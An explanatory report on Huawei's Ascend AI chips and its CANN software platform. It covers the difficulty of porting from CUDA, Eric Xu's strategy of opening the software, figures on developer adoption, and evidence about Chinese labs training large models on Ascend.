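# Eric Xu on CANN, MindSpore and Developer Adoption of Huawei's Ascend Chips

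## Huawei's Ascend software and why developers stay with CUDA

Huawei's Ascend AI chips compete in China with Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Most AI developers learned on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and CUDA programs do not run on Ascend. Huawei has its own platform, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), and since August 2025 it has tried to attract developers by open-sourcing it.

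The main public voice of that effort is Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), who joined Huawei in 1993 and, according to Gizmochina, led its chip design arm HiSilicon from 2008 until 2025. He is deputy chairman and one of the executives who take six-month turns as rotating chairman. Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure* explains that the rotating chairman heads the board and its executive committee. Xu held the post from April to September 2025 and, according to Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman*, took it up again on 1 October 2026. In his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) called the software commitments he had made that August "the company's official response" to its customers.

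### The layers of the software

Most developers program a chip through a framework, usually PyTorch, rather than writing instructions for it directly. In PyTorch, one line of Python can specify a whole mathematical step, such as multiplying two matrices. For each step, the framework calls an operator (or kernel), a small program that performs it on a particular kind of chip. The chip's vendor supplies ready-made operators for common steps and a compiler for new ones. A communication library and a driver sit below these. The library moves data between chips when a model is too big for one, and the driver sends work to the hardware.

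| Level | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with the TorchNPU adapter, or MindSpore |
| Operator libraries | cuDNN, cuBLAS | CANN operator library |
| Operator language and compiler | CUDA C++, nvcc | Ascend C, CANN compilers |
| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA runtime, Nvidia driver | CANN runtime, Ascend driver and firmware |
| Chip | GPUs such as the H100 | Ascend 910B, 910C, 950 series |

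People usually use "CUDA" to mean most of the Nvidia column, and CANN covers roughly the same layers for Huawei. PyTorch appears in both columns, so a developer can move to Ascend without giving it up for MindSpore, Huawei's own framework. But the adapter, TorchNPU, depends on specific versions of the other layers. Huawei's *TorchNPU* page lists the requirements for installing version 2.12.0 as PyTorch 2.12.0, CANN 9.1.0, and a driver and firmware that match the hardware.

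### Moving a PyTorch model to Ascend

Suppose a developer trains a PyTorch language model on Nvidia GPUs. Nearly all of the model uses PyTorch's standard operations, but her team wrote a faster CUDA operator for attention, the step in which the model weighs each piece of text against the others.

To move a PyTorch training script to Ascend, a developer first adds a few import lines at the top. According to Huawei's *Automatic Migration* guide, a simple script needs no other change. The migration tool also replaces NCCL with HCCL, but if the code later checks for the name "nccl", the developer has to correct that by hand. PyTorch describes its dispatcher as the component that routes each operation to the right implementation for the device. After the migration, it sends standard operations to CANN's operators. If CANN has no matching operator, the script stops with an error, and the developer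 must report the missing operator or write it.

Her attention operator is such a gap, since it is written for Nvidia's compiler and hardware. She may find a substitute among Huawei's fused operators, which do several small steps in one go, and MindStudio's *Examples for Fused Operator API Replacement During Migration to Ascend* shows how to swap them in. If her variant of attention is not among them, she writes a new operator in Ascend C, Huawei's low-level language, and connects it to PyTorch through what Huawei's *Adaptation Description* calls a C++ extension. The connection takes less code than the operator. In *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026), the sample code for a far simpler function, the hyperbolic tangent, binds the operator to PyTorch in about a dozen lines, while the operator itself has to set up three data queues and divide the work into tiles.

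She cannot translate the CUDA code line by line, because the two chips split the work differently. Attention consists of a matrix multiplication, a softmax that turns raw scores into weights, and a second matrix multiplication. On an Nvidia GPU, Tensor Cores do the multiplications, CUDA Cores do the softmax, and the two exchange results through a fast memory they share. On an Ascend 910, Cube units do the multiplications and Vector units do the rest. Each has its own memory, so they exchange results through the slower L2 cache and the chip's main memory.

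FlashAttention, the standard fast method on GPUs, cuts the matrices into small blocks and passes them repeatedly between the two kinds of unit. In *FastAttention*, a project of Huawei and Shandong University, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) first ported this method to Ascend unchanged. The small blocks kept the Cube and Vector units waiting for each other and left part of the Cube's buffer empty. The team then exchanged large blocks between the units and split them only inside each unit, so that the Vector units could work on one block while the Cube units multiplied the next. This version ran up to 10.7 times as fast as ordinary attention on Ascend. Ordinary attention doesn't use FlashAttention's block method, so the figure doesn't measure how much the redesign improved on the direct port.

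The developer also has to write the code that moves the data. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) explains that on recent GPUs, a hardware unit fetches tiles of a matrix automatically and hardware barriers keep the steps in order. An Ascend C programmer writes out the whole sequence, which *AscendCraft* (2026) describes as three stages: copy a tile from main memory into an on-chip buffer, compute on it, and copy the result back. The programmer also picks the tile sizes, and if the partial sums outgrow their buffer, the chip has to spill them to main memory, which is slow.

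Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AMLA*, work through a case of this for the compressed form of attention that the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced. The operator keeps a running output of 128 × 512 numbers at 4 bytes each, or 256 KB. Two Vector cores serve each Cube core, so each must hold 128 KB of it in a 192 KB buffer that other data also needs. It does not fit in practice, and every new block of text forces the chip to fetch the running output, update it and write it back. The update is

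O′ = O · exp(m − m′) + P · V

where O is the running output, m the largest score so far, P the softmax weights of the new block (before normalisation) and V its values. A prime marks the value after the new block.

Storing exp(m) · O instead would avoid rescaling the old output, so the chip could add each block's contribution directly in main memory, but exp(m) overflows a 32-bit floating-point number once m passes 88. Liao and colleagues split the factor into a power of two and a remainder between 1/√2 and √2. Multiplying a floating-point number by 2ⁿ only raises its exponent by n, which is the same as adding n × 2²³ to its bits read as an integer. Ascend can do that addition in main memory without loading the matrix.

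Huawei's operator reached 86.8% of the 910's theoretical peak, against 66.7% for DeepSeek's own operator on an Nvidia H800. These are Huawei's figures for one operator on two different chips, but they are good evidence that the 910 can run attention close to its limit. Achieving this may take a team like the paper's eleven authors, who all work at Huawei, and few customers could spare one.

Huawei has tried to make switching from CUDA easier by changing its hardware. The 950 series adds a second programming style, already familiar to CUDA programmers, in which many threads each handle their own piece of data. Xu said this would make development "more user-friendly".

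### What she has to test again

An operator that compiles can still return wrong numbers. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) presents a tool that automatically repairs such operators in Ascend C. The paper lists the usual places to look for the error: the precision used to accumulate 16-bit numbers, the alignment of data in memory, and the edges of tiles. So the developer runs the old and new operators on the same inputs, including some whose lengths do not divide evenly into tiles, and compares the results.

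Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, recommends comparing the whole model layer by layer. Yu had installed two large models on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips, where many of the hardest bugs produced no error message. In one of them, a fault at the boundary between two groups of chips made several parallel streams of numbers identical and corrupted the output.

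Speed needs testing under realistic load. On Yu's machine, throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests, and at six each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its former speed. Both models eventually worked, after Yu applied twelve patches to Huawei's plugin for the inference engine vLLM and switched off several speed features to get correct results. Yu chose workloads that strain the least tested parts of the software, so a simpler model should give less trouble. Later releases have probably fixed some of the faults, but each new release also needs another round of tests.

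Yu's machine did only inference, which tolerates errors and crashes better than training does. Inference runs a finished model for its users. The model first reads the prompt (prefill), which takes a lot of computation, and then writes the answer piece by piece (decode), which depends more on memory speed. Training repeatedly runs data through the model, works out how each parameter should change and applies the changes. This can take weeks on thousands of chips that must stay synchronized. For training, the custom attention operator also needs a companion operator to compute these changes. A small numerical error affects every later update, and a crash loses all the work since the last saved copy. Yu dealt with crashes by having a program check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when it failed. Training runs have no remedy that simple, and some Chinese labs reportedly gave up on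 training with Ascend. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 many Chinese teams were using Ascend for inference and saving their scarce Nvidia chips for large training runs.

### How CUDA keeps its users

Developers on Nvidia chips need much of the same work done, but usually someone else has already done it. CUDA dates from 2007. Its users report bugs, write the operators they lack and often publish them. Universities and employers train engineers on the platform where the jobs are. The next team to choose a platform therefore finds more libraries, fewer bugs and more people to hire on Nvidia's side, and if it chooses Nvidia, its own work adds to that advantage. For example, DeepSeek wrote its fast attention operator for Nvidia's chips and released the code, and Huawei's staff had to write the Ascend counterpart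 themselves.

Blablová and Rahman found that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei was sending its own engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help port their CUDA code. In TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* (2025), Xu concedes that Huawei's tools still lag behind Nvidia's and says that engineers who know Nvidia's are reluctant to switch, which he puts down to habit. That seems to understate their reasons, because an engineer who leaves CUDA also gives up the benefit of years of other people's debugging.

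Huawei also cannot clear the backlog permanently. *CANN Bench* (2026), an Ascend operator test suite with a Huawei contact author, points out that each new family of models brings new variants of attention, which someone must fit to the chip's buffers.

AI coding tools could in principle do that work, but so far language models have seen much less Ascend C than CUDA, because little Ascend C code is public. *AgenticCANN* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that without extra help, standard models could write Ascend C that compiled only for the simplest operators, which treat each number separately. When the team supplied structured notes on the hardware and worked examples, the success rate on these operators rose from 57% to 86%. Every method failed on one operator, which adds a bias across a matrix. The experiments used DeepSeek's V4 models, and stronger models may do better. The gain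 from the notes and examples suggests that much of the problem is missing documentation, which Huawei can fix faster than it can recruit a generation of engineers.

A team that uses only PyTorch's standard operations has much less to lose by leaving CUDA than one with a library of custom operators. Software was also only part of Nvidia's lead in China, and Blablová and Rahman think the shortage of domestic chips probably mattered more.

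### Ascend, CANN and MindSpore to 2024

Huawei launched the Ascend 310 in 2018 and the larger 910 in 2019. Blablová and Rahman date CANN's introduction to 2019. According to China Daily's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025), Huawei said in August 2025 that CANN had been in development for seven years, so work may have begun in 2018, a year before its release. MindSpore came out alongside the 910 in August 2019, and Huawei published its source code in March 2020. The 910B chip followed in 2022 and the 910C in 2024.

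The United States sanctioned Huawei in the spring of 2019, just as these products were reaching the market. Huawei went ahead with the 910 but had few to sell. "We didn't dare sell them to internet customers", Xu recalled in the TMTPost interview; the chips went to key national industries and public services.

Xu described this as a supply problem, but it also matters for the software. China's internet companies had large engineering teams and ran AI at a scale that exposes faults quickly, so they were probably the customers most able to improve CANN. In its first years, CANN got few bug reports or operators from them, while their engineers kept writing for CUDA. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. In his 2025 keynote, Xu said Ascend customers had sent many complaints and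 suggestions in the months after DeepSeek released its open model that January.

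## Xu's case for an open ecosystem independent of CUDA

Xu announced four decisions about Huawei's AI business at an Ascend industry summit in Beijing on 5 August 2025. He repeated them on 18 September in his keynote at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai.

| Subject | Decision | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Huawei makes its AI money from hardware | None |
| CANN | Open interfaces for the compiler and virtual instruction set, open source for the rest | 31 December 2025 for the 910B and 910C; later versions at each product launch |
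| Mind series (application kits and tools) | Fully open source | 31 December 2025 |
| openPangu (Huawei's foundation models) | Fully open source | None given |

### What Huawei opened and what it kept

Xu describes a narrower release than China Daily, which reported the August announcement as a full open-source release. In Xu's account, most of CANN becomes open source, so outsiders can read the code, change it and run their own version under the licence. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, Huawei opens only the interfaces, so outsiders learn what these parts accept and return but don't get the code.

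The compiler turns an operator's source code into instructions for the chip. A virtual instruction set is an intermediate set of generic instructions that the vendor's tools translate for each chip model. Nvidia's is PTX, which helps old programs run on new chips and gives designers of new programming languages a fixed target to compile to.

The developer whose custom attention operator runs too slowly on Ascend can find and fix the fault herself if it lies in Huawei's operator library or runtime. If she dislikes Ascend C, she can in principle build another language on top of the virtual instructions. But if Huawei's compiler orders her instructions badly, she can only rewrite her code until the result improves, or report the problem and wait for Huawei to fix it.

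Xu gave no reason for the exception. A compiler's source code reveals a lot about how a chip works, which may be the reason. Nvidia similarly publishes the PTX specification but not the code of the tool that turns PTX into machine instructions. CANN is therefore more open than CUDA mainly in its libraries and runtime.

### The argument in steps

Xu gave his reasons partly in the keynote and partly in his September 2025 interview with TMTPost. Put together, they run roughly like this:

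1. Huawei earns its AI money from hardware, so it loses little by giving software away.
2. The more people use and improve the software, the more hardware Huawei can sell.
3. Nvidia controls CUDA, so Huawei can't count on staying compatible with it.
4. Huawei therefore has to build its own ecosystem, even if that takes longer.

Xu told TMTPost that Huawei had agreed internally to make its money from Ascend hardware. UnifiedBus, Huawei's protocol for linking chips, most clearly shows why this strategy favors open software. TMTPost argues that no real ecosystem would grow around the protocol if only Huawei used it. The same reasoning fits CANN, where each bug an outsider fixes saves Huawei work and makes the chips a little more attractive.

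But a hardware business doesn't have to open its software. Nvidia also earns its money mainly from hardware, and it gives CUDA away free while keeping much of the code closed. Nvidia already has the developers and wants to keep them, whereas Huawei still has to attract them. At present, each new developer doesn't necessarily bring Huawei a sale either, because chips are in short supply. According to 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), Xu told reporters in September 2026 that Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for China. While the shortage lasts, openness mainly helps Huawei improve its software and gain customers for later years.

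Xu told TMTPost, "We don't support the CUDA ecosystem". He asked what would happen if Huawei invested heavily in compatibility, especially with older versions, and "one day it becomes incompatible or unavailable".

CUDA could become incompatible as Nvidia develops it, because anyone who copies it has to work from what Nvidia has already published and so tends to support older features. CUDA could also become unavailable if Nvidia or the US government barred its use on Huawei's chips. Huawei has some reason to fear this. Xu recalled that Intel once let Huawei use its protocols for linking processors, but Huawei later lost that access. In 2024 Nvidia banned translation layers, which let finished CUDA programs run on other companies' chips, for CUDA 11.6 and later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei is making its Ascend AI GPU software toolkit open-source*.

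A chipmaker can still offer some CUDA compatibility under a ban on translation layers, in a way Nvidia would find much harder to stop. It can write its own compiler for CUDA-style source code and supply its own versions of the libraries. Developers then recompile the programs they wrote themselves.

Xu also told TMTPost that Huawei's AI stack, from chip design to software, relies on no Western ecosystem. That may be true for customers who use MindSpore, which Huawei pursued although many experts opposed it, but not for those who use PyTorch, which Huawei supports but which began at Meta. PyTorch is open source, though, so nobody can take back the code already published. In practice, Huawei accepts Western software as long as no competitor controls it, and keeps MindSpore as a fallback.

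### The case for staying compatible

Many other Chinese chip companies have kept to CUDA, which TMTPost describes as the safer path. The GPU maker Moore Threads has a toolkit named MUSA. According to *国产 AI 芯片软件生态白皮书*, a white paper on Chinese AI chip software, MUSA has its own compiler and runtime, and developers can use it to speed up programs much as they would use CUDA.

This could save the developer with the attention operator most of the work. On an Ascend 910 she has to redesign the operator around separate Cube and Vector units, while on a GPU that accepts CUDA-style code she can recompile it, then test and tune it. She and her colleagues don't have to learn a new platform, and when a lab publishes a faster operator in CUDA, she can probably use that too. The chipmaker benefits from nearly twenty years of other people's work. If Nvidia later found a way to block new versions, programs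 that already ran would keep running, and the chipmaker would have won customers in the meantime.

A separate platform for each chip also takes up more of developers' time. "We cannot let developers adapt to different toolchains for each vendor", Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at Moore Threads, said in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). She wants one set of code to work on all Chinese chips. Moore Threads competes with Huawei, so she has an interest in saying this, but her point is sound, because if four vendors each have their own operator language, developers have to write the attention operator four times.

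Xu accepts that his approach is slower. "I'd rather suffer in the short term", he told TMTPost. The 910's design also supports his approach, though he didn't make that argument there. Code written for Nvidia's GPUs should suit Moore Threads' GPUs fairly well, but the 910 works so differently that Huawei's researchers had to redesign FlashAttention for it. A CUDA compiler for the 910 would probably have produced many programs that ran correctly but slowly. Huawei is also large enough to pay for its own platform and to persuade some engineers to learn it. Xu's strategy would make little sense for a smaller company with GPU-like chips.

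### What the Ascend 950 changes

In March 2026, customers seemed to be getting some of the compatibility that Xu had refused. Reuters' *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026) cites three anonymous people who said that tech companies were much happier with the 950PR than with earlier Ascend chips. It was more compatible with CUDA, responded faster and made it easier for developers to move their models over. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it, although Huawei had struggled to sell the 910C to big private tech companies in large quantities. The 950PR had only slightly more raw computing power than the 910C, so software may explain much of the change. Huawei did not reply to Reuters.

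The likely explanation is the thread-based programming style that Xu had announced for the 950. Earlier Ascend chips use SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction performs the same operation on a block of numbers. This works well when the data is stored in order. With the new style, SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), the programmer writes the steps for one item, and each thread applies them to its own item and can compute its own memory address.

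A shopping site's recommendation model might need the data for 1,000 products whose rows lie far apart in a table of millions. With SIMD, the programmer first has to gather those rows into blocks, but with SIMT she can have each thread fetch one product's row, as a CUDA programmer normally would.

The 950 also reads memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512. If each product's row holds 64 numbers of 2 bytes each, the row takes up 128 bytes. The older chip has to move at least 512 bytes to read it, three quarters of which is waste. For 1,000 scattered rows, the older chip moves 512 KB, while the 950 can move as little as 128 KB. Data stored in one long block gains little from the smaller reads.

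In *Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers*, Zuhair adds details about the software, which he calls CANN Next. He writes that it borrows thread blocks (groups of threads that work together), warps (smaller groups that run in step) and kernel launches (the commands that start an operator) from CUDA. He says developers write code that feels like CUDA, with thread counts and block sizes tuned for Ascend, rather than having CANN Next translate CUDA programs. He names no source for these details, but they fit what Xu had announced.

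"More compatible" therefore probably means that CUDA programmers can reuse their skills and the structure of some of their code. An operator that mainly looks up and combines scattered numbers should be fairly easy to port. Attention will take more work because it relies on matrix multiplications, which the Cube units still do, and Xu presented SIMT as an improvement to vector processing.

None of this makes Huawei depend on Nvidia, so Xu hasn't had to give up his refusal. But he has accommodated the other side's best argument. He had attributed engineers' reluctance to switch to habit, and the 950 lets them keep some of those habits. Huawei has also become more explicit about working with other people's software. In *AI Full Stack Redefined*, a slide deck from April 2026, it promises to embrace mainstream open-source frameworks and programming languages. In December 2026 Shao Lixin, who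 heads CANN at Huawei, said that compatibility with mainstream communities would let researchers bring their existing work across, according to 中华网's *技术为刃、巅峰突围* (2026).

Liao Heng, HiSilicon's chief scientist, thinks CUDA is becoming less important. As 芯智讯 reports, he told the September 2026 press round table that Ascend's main obstacle two years earlier had been software, because all of academia had grown up with CUDA. He said models have since become so fine-grained that PyTorch alone no longer produces efficient programs. Researchers at frontier labs now write large custom operators themselves, using new languages with their own compilers.

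Triton, which OpenAI developed, and TileLang are two such languages. The developer describes the computation tile by tile, and the compiler does much of the work of adapting it to the chip. With a good compiler for each chip, nearly the same source code could run on Nvidia and Ascend. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek cited both TileLang and CUDA operators when it released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025.

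Liao works for Huawei and gave no figures. If he is right, Moore Threads gains less from its compatibility with CUDA, and Huawei has less need to teach every developer Ascend C. A lab's choice of chip would then depend more on how well the new languages compile for Ascend. Outsiders can help improve part of that compilation, but the last steps use Huawei's compiler, whose code they can't change.

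### What Huawei delivered

Two days after Xu's keynote, Zhang Dixuan, president of Huawei's Ascend computing business, gave a more detailed schedule. In Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), he promised to publish all CANN operators on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, by late September 2025. The schedule for December included Ascend C, several specialised libraries, GE (the graph engine, which plans how a whole model runs) and the inference engine MindIE. He also launched a technical steering committee for CANN.

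Huawei seems to have kept roughly to this schedule, judging by its own accounts. GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026), a short news item of 13 February, announces completion in its headline and reports on a briefing by Li Yongle, head of Huawei's open-source computing business. It lists no components, so it doesn't show whether everything was out by 31 December. Huawei's April slides also describe CANN, MindSpore and the Mind series as "open source and open access".

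Huawei supports many outside frameworks. Li said that Ascend worked with more than 50 open-source projects, including PyTorch, Triton, vLLM and verl, a library for reinforcement learning. Huawei is also investing in ONNX, an open format for exchanging models. ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains that this should let companies train a model on other hardware and then run it efficiently on Ascend. Support can still be patchy, as Yu's trouble with vLLM showed.

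CANN now has the committees of a typical open-source project. 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026) reports that it has project management committees and special interest groups besides the technical steering committee. Companies and universities can join the interest groups, some of which cover whole industries, such as electric power and transport. Huawei probably still has most of the influence. For example, 中华网's *CANN全面开源开放，共赢AI技术生态* (2026) reports that a Huawei manager, Shao, presented the community's strategy at an open-source conference in August 2026.

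Zhang also promised outside developers 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power and 30,000 development boards every year. Xu said Huawei's 384-chip SuperPoD peaks at 300 PFLOPS, so if both figures use the same number format, the promised computing power equals five of these machines, or 1,920 910C chips. That is plenty for writing and testing operators, but not for training many large models.

Developers can now get some computing power through CANNLab, a free cloud service. It provides access to Ascend chips, a preinstalled copy of CANN and a browser-based code editor, so a student can write an operator without owning Ascend hardware. An AI assistant, CANNBot, helps write, debug and tune the code, and another service, CANNJudge, offers practice problems with public rankings. These tools should also help with the shortage of public Ascend C code if users publish what they write.

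Huawei has been adding Ascend to university AI courses since 2020 through a programme with China's Ministry of Education. 中华网's *2026 CANN挑战赛巅峰之战，一触即发！* (2026), a promotional article, reports 25 CANN courses developed with universities and training sessions that reached more than 8,000 students. It describes a national contest in which students write operators in Ascend C and win points for correctness and speed. The contest drew 20,513 students from 524 universities. They formed more than 17,000 teams, so most must have entered alone, and 38 teams reached the final in December. If academics' long experience with CUDA was as large an obstacle as Liao says, training students is a sensible use of Huawei's money, but it will take years to have much effect.

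### Four million developers

According to Li's February briefing, Ascend had 4 million developers and more than 3,000 software partners. GMT8 Press does not define "developer", and later figures for the CANN community are far smaller. In September 2026, Zhu Zhaosheng, Huawei's head of computing strategy, said that the community had more than 5,200 monthly active users, according to 财联社's *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026). 中华网 reports that it had more than 25,000 developers in total by 1 December. That is about 0.6% of the 4 million Ascend developers given in Li's briefing.

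The figures can all be true. Someone who runs a PyTorch model on Ascend may never look at CANN's code, just as most people who rely on CUDA never write an operator. The 4 million may include everyone who registered an account, took a course or downloaded a tool. If so, it is a rough measure of how many people have heard of Ascend or tried it, but a poor measure of how many could port a difficult operator.

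More than 85% of the community's 25,000 developers come from outside Huawei, but the contest's 20,513 students could make up most of the total if they had to join the community to take part. The 85% share also doesn't measure how much of the code outside developers wrote. 中华网 puts the community's code at 46.7 million lines. In September, Zhu said that it was adding more than 30,000 lines a day, and at that rate 46.7 million lines would take over four years. CANN had been opening up for only 16 months, so Huawei's engineers probably wrote most of the code before its release.

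中华网 also reports nearly 97 million downloads, or almost 4,000 for each developer in the community. Automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same files probably account for most of them. The 5,200 monthly users are a better guide to how many people work directly with CANN's code. Zhu said CANN had been China's most active open-source community since June.

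## Whether Chinese AI labs can train models on Ascend

Labs train large language models in two main stages. In pre-training, the model starts with random parameters and learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training then adjusts the model with far less data, for example to make it follow instructions. Pre-training can occupy thousands of chips for months, so it is a harder test of Ascend than post-training.

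### The failed R2 run

In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Ascend chips crashed often and that CANN had many bugs. Huawei has since changed both the chips and the software, so that report is mostly out of date. The newspaper's August 2025 report matters more because it concerned DeepSeek, one of China's strongest labs, which had Huawei's help.

According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model*, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Ascend after R1 succeeded in January 2025. DeepSeek reportedly tried, but ran into unstable performance, slow links between chips and the limits of CANN. Huawei sent a team of engineers, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Ascend for inference, and missed R2's planned launch in May.

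All of this comes from anonymous sources. Three people described the official encouragement. One person called the failed training a main reason for the delay, though an earlier report had also attributed it to a shortage of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware doesn't say how many people described the failed run or the engineers' visit. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei seems to have publicly confirmed any of it.

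We also can't tell from the story which part of Ascend failed. In each step of a training run, the chips do their share of the calculation and then exchange results. If the run stalls during the exchange, a chip may have failed, a link may have dropped data, or Huawei's communication library may have a bug. All three cause the same timeout on the other chips. Engineers can tell these causes apart by checking logs or repeating the run with one part replaced, but nobody has published such tests for R2.

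DeepSeek's training methods may have added to its difficulties. The lab trained in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, but according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the 910C doesn't support FP8 natively. Using 16-bit numbers instead doubles the memory the data needs and the traffic between chips. Better software could have reduced this overhead but not removed it.

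DeepSeek also had only about four months between R1 and the planned launch. The R2 case is therefore fairly good evidence that in early 2025 even an excellent lab couldn't quickly move its training to Ascend, but much weaker evidence about what a lab could do with a year, or with a model designed for the chip. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Huawei probably had "growing pains" and would catch up in time.

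### Xu's answer to the sceptics

A month after the R2 story, Xu told TMTPost why he thought labs hesitated. He compared choosing Ascend to dating, because a lab can't know whether the chips suit it until it tries them. He said labs should solve any problems that come up, and asked, "If company A can use it, why can't company B?" In the same interview, he admitted that Huawei's tools lagged and blamed engineers' habits.

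DeepSeek reportedly followed Xu's advice by trying Ascend and working with Huawei's engineers on the problems it found, but it still had not completed a training run. Habit doesn't explain that failure, though it may explain why some labs never try Ascend. Xu could reply that DeepSeek stopped too early, and DeepSeek's later work on Ascend gives that reply some support.

In answer to his question about companies A and B, Huawei had the best published results on Ascend in 2025. It could shape its models to suit the chip and ask the chip's designers for help.

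### Models that labs have trained on Ascend

| Model | Trained on Ascend by | Parameters | Ascend chips | Stages on Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (April 2025) | Huawei | 135 billion | 8,192 | Pre-training and post-training |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | Huawei | 718 billion | About 6,000 | Pre-training and post-training |
| GLM-Image (January 2026) | Zhipu | 9 billion in one part | Not disclosed | That part began from an earlier model |
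| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (mid-2026) | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | 1.6 trillion | Reportedly about 1,000 | Post-training only |
| Xing4.1-Preview (November 2026) | China Telecom | 285 billion | 8,192 | Pre-training and post-training |

Huawei had published both Pangu reports before the R2 story appeared. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes pre-training a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, on 13.2 trillion tokens. Utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak used for the model's calculations, was about 52%. The model's prediction error fell without the sudden spikes that can ruin a long run. The team credits this to its choice of starting parameters and an extra step that keeps the numbers in each layer within a stable range. The lack of spikes also suggests that hardware and software faults weren't seriously corrupting the calculations.

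Much of the efficiency came from scheduling. The team divided the model's layers among 8 groups of chips, which worked like stations on an assembly line. The later stations wait at the start of each step and the earlier ones wait at the end. The idle share is

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

where p is the number of stations and n the number of small batches that pass through in a step. Pangu Ultra processed 2,048 text sequences per step, spread over 128 copies of the model, so each copy handled 16. With p = 8 and n = 16, the chips stand idle for 7/23 of the time, or about 30%. The team then split each station's layers into six smaller groups and interleaved them. That multiplies the n in the formula by six, and the idle share falls to 7/103, or 6.8%.

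Engineers use the same technique on Nvidia chips. Huawei's team trained both Pangu models with Megatron, a training library from Nvidia, together with Huawei's own MindSpeed. Neither report describes using MindSpore for the training. So Xu's claim that Huawei's AI stack relies on no Western ecosystem doesn't hold even for Huawei's own flagship models of 2025.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which is harder to run efficiently across many chips. An MoE model sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, so this one used only 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters at a time. This reduces computation, but the chips have to send tokens to whichever chips hold the chosen experts. Utilisation rose from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30.0% on about 6,000 after the team reorganised communication and memory. The cluster then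 processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that speed, training on as many tokens as Pangu Ultra would take about 105 days.

The team chose the model's shape to suit the hardware by simulating around 10,000 configurations and picking one of the fastest. For example, it made matrix dimensions multiples of 256 so that the matrices, once split among chips, would still divide evenly into the 16 × 16 blocks that the Cube unit multiplies. DeepSeek had developed its models and training methods on Nvidia hardware and couldn't expect the same fit, so the Pangu reports and the R2 story can both be true.

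In January 2026, Zhipu, a Chinese lab independent of Huawei, announced GLM-Image, an image generator it said was trained on Ascend. Zhipu built the 9-billion-parameter part from an earlier language model, which let it skip much of the most compute-intensive training, and it didn't disclose the scale of the rest of the training. GLM-Image suggests that an outside lab could complete a training project on Ascend, but it is little evidence about runs on thousands of chips.

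In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been post-trained on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a July report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, probably describes the same project. DeepSeek had already pre-trained the model, and the institute specialised it in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport.

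The institute's measurements show the problems a lab can face when it trains a model on Ascend that wasn't designed for the chip. With publicly available training recipes, utilisation was only 11.67%, and communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. Much of the calculation was also slow. DeepSeek's sparse attention looks up selected pieces of earlier text instead of all of it, so the chip has to gather scattered data. The sparse attention operators took about a quarter of the computing time, more than the large matrix multiplications, but the vector units were calculating for only about 9.5% of the time these operators ran. The matrix multiplications kept the Cube units busy more than 90% of the time.

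The institute reorganised the work across chips and built an AI agent to optimise Ascend C operators. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, so a job that would have taken a month could now take about ten days. DeepSeek may have had similar problems with slow communication and badly fitting operators on R2, though V4-Pro is a different model. The 950's new programming style and smaller memory reads should help especially with the scattered data.

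As late as June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training. In November, China Telecom supplied better evidence that labs can train models on Ascend. *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (量子位, 2026) reports that the company trained Xing4.1-Preview entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore. The model uses 17 billion of its 285 billion parameters for each token and has a context window of a million tokens. It ranked third for both coding and agent tasks in November's SuperCLUE tests, and its coding score was ten points higher than that of a July version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

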